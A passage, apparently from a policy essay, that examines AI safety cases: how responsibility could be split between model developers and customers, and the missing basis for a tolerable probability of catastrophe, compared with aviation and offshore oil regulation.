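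Each point holds for different hazards. A hospital or an army can analyse its own use of a model, which a developer cannot do for every customer. But only the developer can decide whether to offer the model to the public, including people who want a pathogen, and no customer's safety case would cover them. Aviation similarly divides the work between engine makers and aircraft makers. In AI, developers could write safety cases for misuse and loss of control, and customers could write them for each sensitive use. Neither side has worked out how the two kinds of case would fit together, or who would be responsible for a harm that both left out.

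The defenders have not explained where the limit would come from. Buhl and colleagues chose 1 in 10 million as an example, and Anthropic wanted a bound on the probability of catastrophe without saying how low it should be. Even the model argument in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* states its top-level goal, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", without a probability. The paper suggests that the ALARP principle can help where the possible harm is so large that it seems infinite. But no precaution is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss, so somebody would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a probability low enough to accept.

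Khlaaf and Myers West propose that bodies bringing together civil society, legislators and judges should do this. The methods they recommend were designed mainly for accidents in a known system, and they do not explain how an engineer would use them to list the hazards of a model with millions of unpredictable users, some of them hostile. Offshore oil regulation also fell short of their standard of democratic deliberation. Ministers made the 1992 regulations under an Act of Parliament, after a public inquiry, but the limit of once in 1,000 years appeared in a regulator's guidance.

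They accept that agreeing on tolerances for AI could take years or decades, but do not say what developers of civilian models should do until then. If the companies continue, they will keep setting the tolerance themselves, and if they have to wait, the tolerance is in effect zero. No legislature has chosen either outcome.
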